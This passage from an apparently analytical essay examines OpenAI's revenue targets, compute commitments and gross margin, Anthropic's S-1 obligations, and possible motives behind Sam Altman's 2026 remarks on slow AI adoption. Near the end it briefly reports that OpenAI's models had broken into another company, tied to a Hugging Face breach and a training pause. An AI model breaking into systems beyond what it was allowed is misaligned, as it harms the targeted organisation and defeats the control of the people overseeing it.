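Each year from 2027 to 2030 would bring in only the revenue planned for the year before. The total shortfall over those years would be about $240 billion, roughly twice what OpenAI raised in March.

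The damage would depend on whether OpenAI could reduce its computing bills. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so it keeps 33 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of providing the service. Losing $240 billion of revenue would reduce its gross profit by about $80 billion if it could cut those costs in step with sales, but by nearly the full $240 billion if it had already committed to paying for the computers.

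Anthropic has the same problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its cloud commitments remain. According to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, by early October the company had promised to spend at least $518 billion over ten years and couldn't cancel 80% of that. A month later its commitments were $895 billion.

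The 65% figure assumes steady growth, but companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, so OpenAI probably needs to grow faster than that in the first years. Its run rate of $50 billion at the end of September lowers the growth it needs to reach the same forecast to about 58% a year.

### The opposite admission in July

Less than a month before the Senra interview came out, Altman admitted to having been too cautious about demand. On *Invest Like the Best*, he said that OpenAI's biggest worry in early 2025 was whether it would have enough revenue to pay for the computing power it was buying. It started consumer apps and media products partly to have another use for the chips if sales were slow. In 龙's Chinese translation of the transcript, Altman says this now sounds absurd because the whole industry's revenue has risen so steeply.

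He also said OpenAI had not bought enough computing power. He believes demand for AI is practically unlimited if the AI is good enough and cheap enough. Podcast Alpha quotes him as saying he had "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets".

OpenAI had therefore prepared for slow adoption in 2025, and Altman regretted it. In August he said everyone had been too ambitious about timelines. Other OpenAI executives were also describing strong demand. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) reports that Friar spoke of "a vertical wall of demand" for the company's products on 30 April. But she was answering reports of missed internal targets, and she would not say that OpenAI had hit every one.

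Altman's two remarks can both be right, because in July he was talking about how much customers pay for AI and in August about whether established businesses lose customers to newcomers. For example, if a bank paid OpenAI $10 million for agents that maintain its old accounting software, OpenAI's revenue would rise and the company that sells the software would keep its customer.

But the July remarks weaken his explanation. If OpenAI can't supply all the AI that people would buy, some of the delay comes from a shortage of computing power, as it did when OpenAI kept Dots from most of its subscribers for two months. Altman did not mention computing power when he told Senra about inertia.

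### Can revenue grow while most people carry on as before?

It can, if a few customers use AI very heavily. A firm with 1,000 employees might pay $25 a month each for 990 of them to use ChatGPT, or $297,000 a year. The other ten might be programmers who each use $600 worth of agents a day, or $1.5 million in total over 250 working days. Those ten, 1% of the staff, would account for more than four-fifths of the bill. The firm could double its spending on AI by adding a dozen such programmers, even if everyone else worked as before.

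There is some evidence of this pattern. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of Codex users among OpenAI's staff were each generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. 程 reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Some investors guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that many programmers use. If so, a few customers can represent many users, and Anthropic's revenue was less concentrated than it looks.

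Only about one in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. OpenAI's business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Without a breakdown by customer, it's impossible to tell how much of this growth came from firms already using AI heavily. Some of it came from new users, as weekly users of OpenAI's coding and work products doubled between late July and mid-August to 20 million.

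Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who don't change how they work, including those who only ask ChatGPT for recipes. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, although Altman had once called advertising a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). But advertising had a revenue run rate of only $1 billion in August, about a fortieth of OpenAI's total.

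OpenAI also benefits much less from customer inertia than older software companies do. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told staff in July that some people who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, heavily ended up with "a very high bill" and started looking for an alternative, Quartz reports. Sacra says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. If the heaviest users are also the quickest to leave, OpenAI's revenue could fall as suddenly as it rose.

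### Why might Altman have said it?

Altman may have been candid. If so, he should have said the same to different audiences, even when it didn't help him, and he did. He complained about slow diffusion early in 2026, and in May he told the audience in Sydney that he had been wrong about entry-level jobs. He also told Senra that the missing step in AI was "mostly a product failure", which doesn't help him sell AI products. But he was only partly candid, since he blamed customers for his mistaken guess about 2023 and didn't say which of OpenAI's published forecasts he now doubted.

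Perhaps Altman wanted to calm the public before a listing. Gizmodo says he was backtracking as he faced a backlash against data centres, high costs for customers and other hurdles. A "smoother and slower" transition sounds less alarming. OpenAI was also trying to win goodwill in other ways, and by July it was in early talks to give the American government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion.

If Altman was trying to calm people, his later statements worked against that. Within two weeks he called the next models "sobering for everybody", and in October he said the world should accept some bad things happening. His gratitude also has a simpler explanation. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, he had said on *Invest Like the Best* that AI development might need to slow down to give society time to adapt. If he believed that, he had good reason to welcome inertia, whether or not OpenAI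 was about to go public.

Altman may have wanted to lower investors' expectations, but OpenAI was giving them figures that would raise those expectations. The second-quarter results had just disappointed some shareholders, and it would have been convenient to blame customers' habits. American securities law also restricts how a company preparing to list can promote its shares, so a cautious remark was safer than a boast. However, OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up in July, and the following month it gave them the information behind the $70 billion run rate. Revenue then rose by almost half in the third quarter, so there was little disappointment to prepare them for.

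Gizmodo reads the remark as "a camouflaged sales pitch" and connects it with the gradual arrival of superintelligence that Altman described in *The Gentle Singularity*. On this reading, he concedes that the timelines were too ambitious in order to make superintelligence seem inevitable. His words partly fit, because he spoke of "this big transition in front of us" as definitely coming and went on to talk about the products that might bring it.

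Altman's statement would be a strange way to sell AI to businesses, however. A software company that believes him can renew its old contracts and wait, whereas Lütke's prediction would require it to act this year. The statement makes more sense as an attempt to sell worried citizens on the idea of superintelligence, but that is hard to distinguish from calming the public. Altman also made the same argument in June 2025, well before OpenAI filed for a listing, as we would expect if he simply believes it.

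Any self-interested explanation of Altman's admission has to account for the harm it could do. OpenAI signed its computing contracts on the assumption that it will soon earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and its suppliers' share prices depend partly on that. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares fell sharply when the $50 billion run rate came out in October. They fell even though the revenue correction was mostly about accounting and OpenAI had lost no customers. When Altman says that customers are slow to change, he invites investors to doubt every forecast OpenAI has given them.

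Altman's admission carried little risk in practice, because he gave no date or revenue figure that investors could use in a financial model, and OpenAI had no public share price to fall. His willingness to make it is therefore only modest evidence that he was sincere. The stronger evidence is that he had been making the same complaint for months, before and after OpenAI filed to go public.

A motive also doesn't settle whether the claim is true. When Altman announced the training pause in August, one user on X suggested the real aim was to "stop torching cash" before the listing. OpenAI did have a reason to save money, but its models had also just broken into another company. Similarly, Altman might be right that a slow transition is happening even if OpenAI would benefit from one.

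OpenAI's prospectus, the document it must publish before it sells shares, should be a better guide to what the company believes than a podcast. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, and they have to describe the main risks to their business in it. If Altman thinks customers are changing more slowly than OpenAI planned for, the prospectus should list slow adoption as one of those risks.
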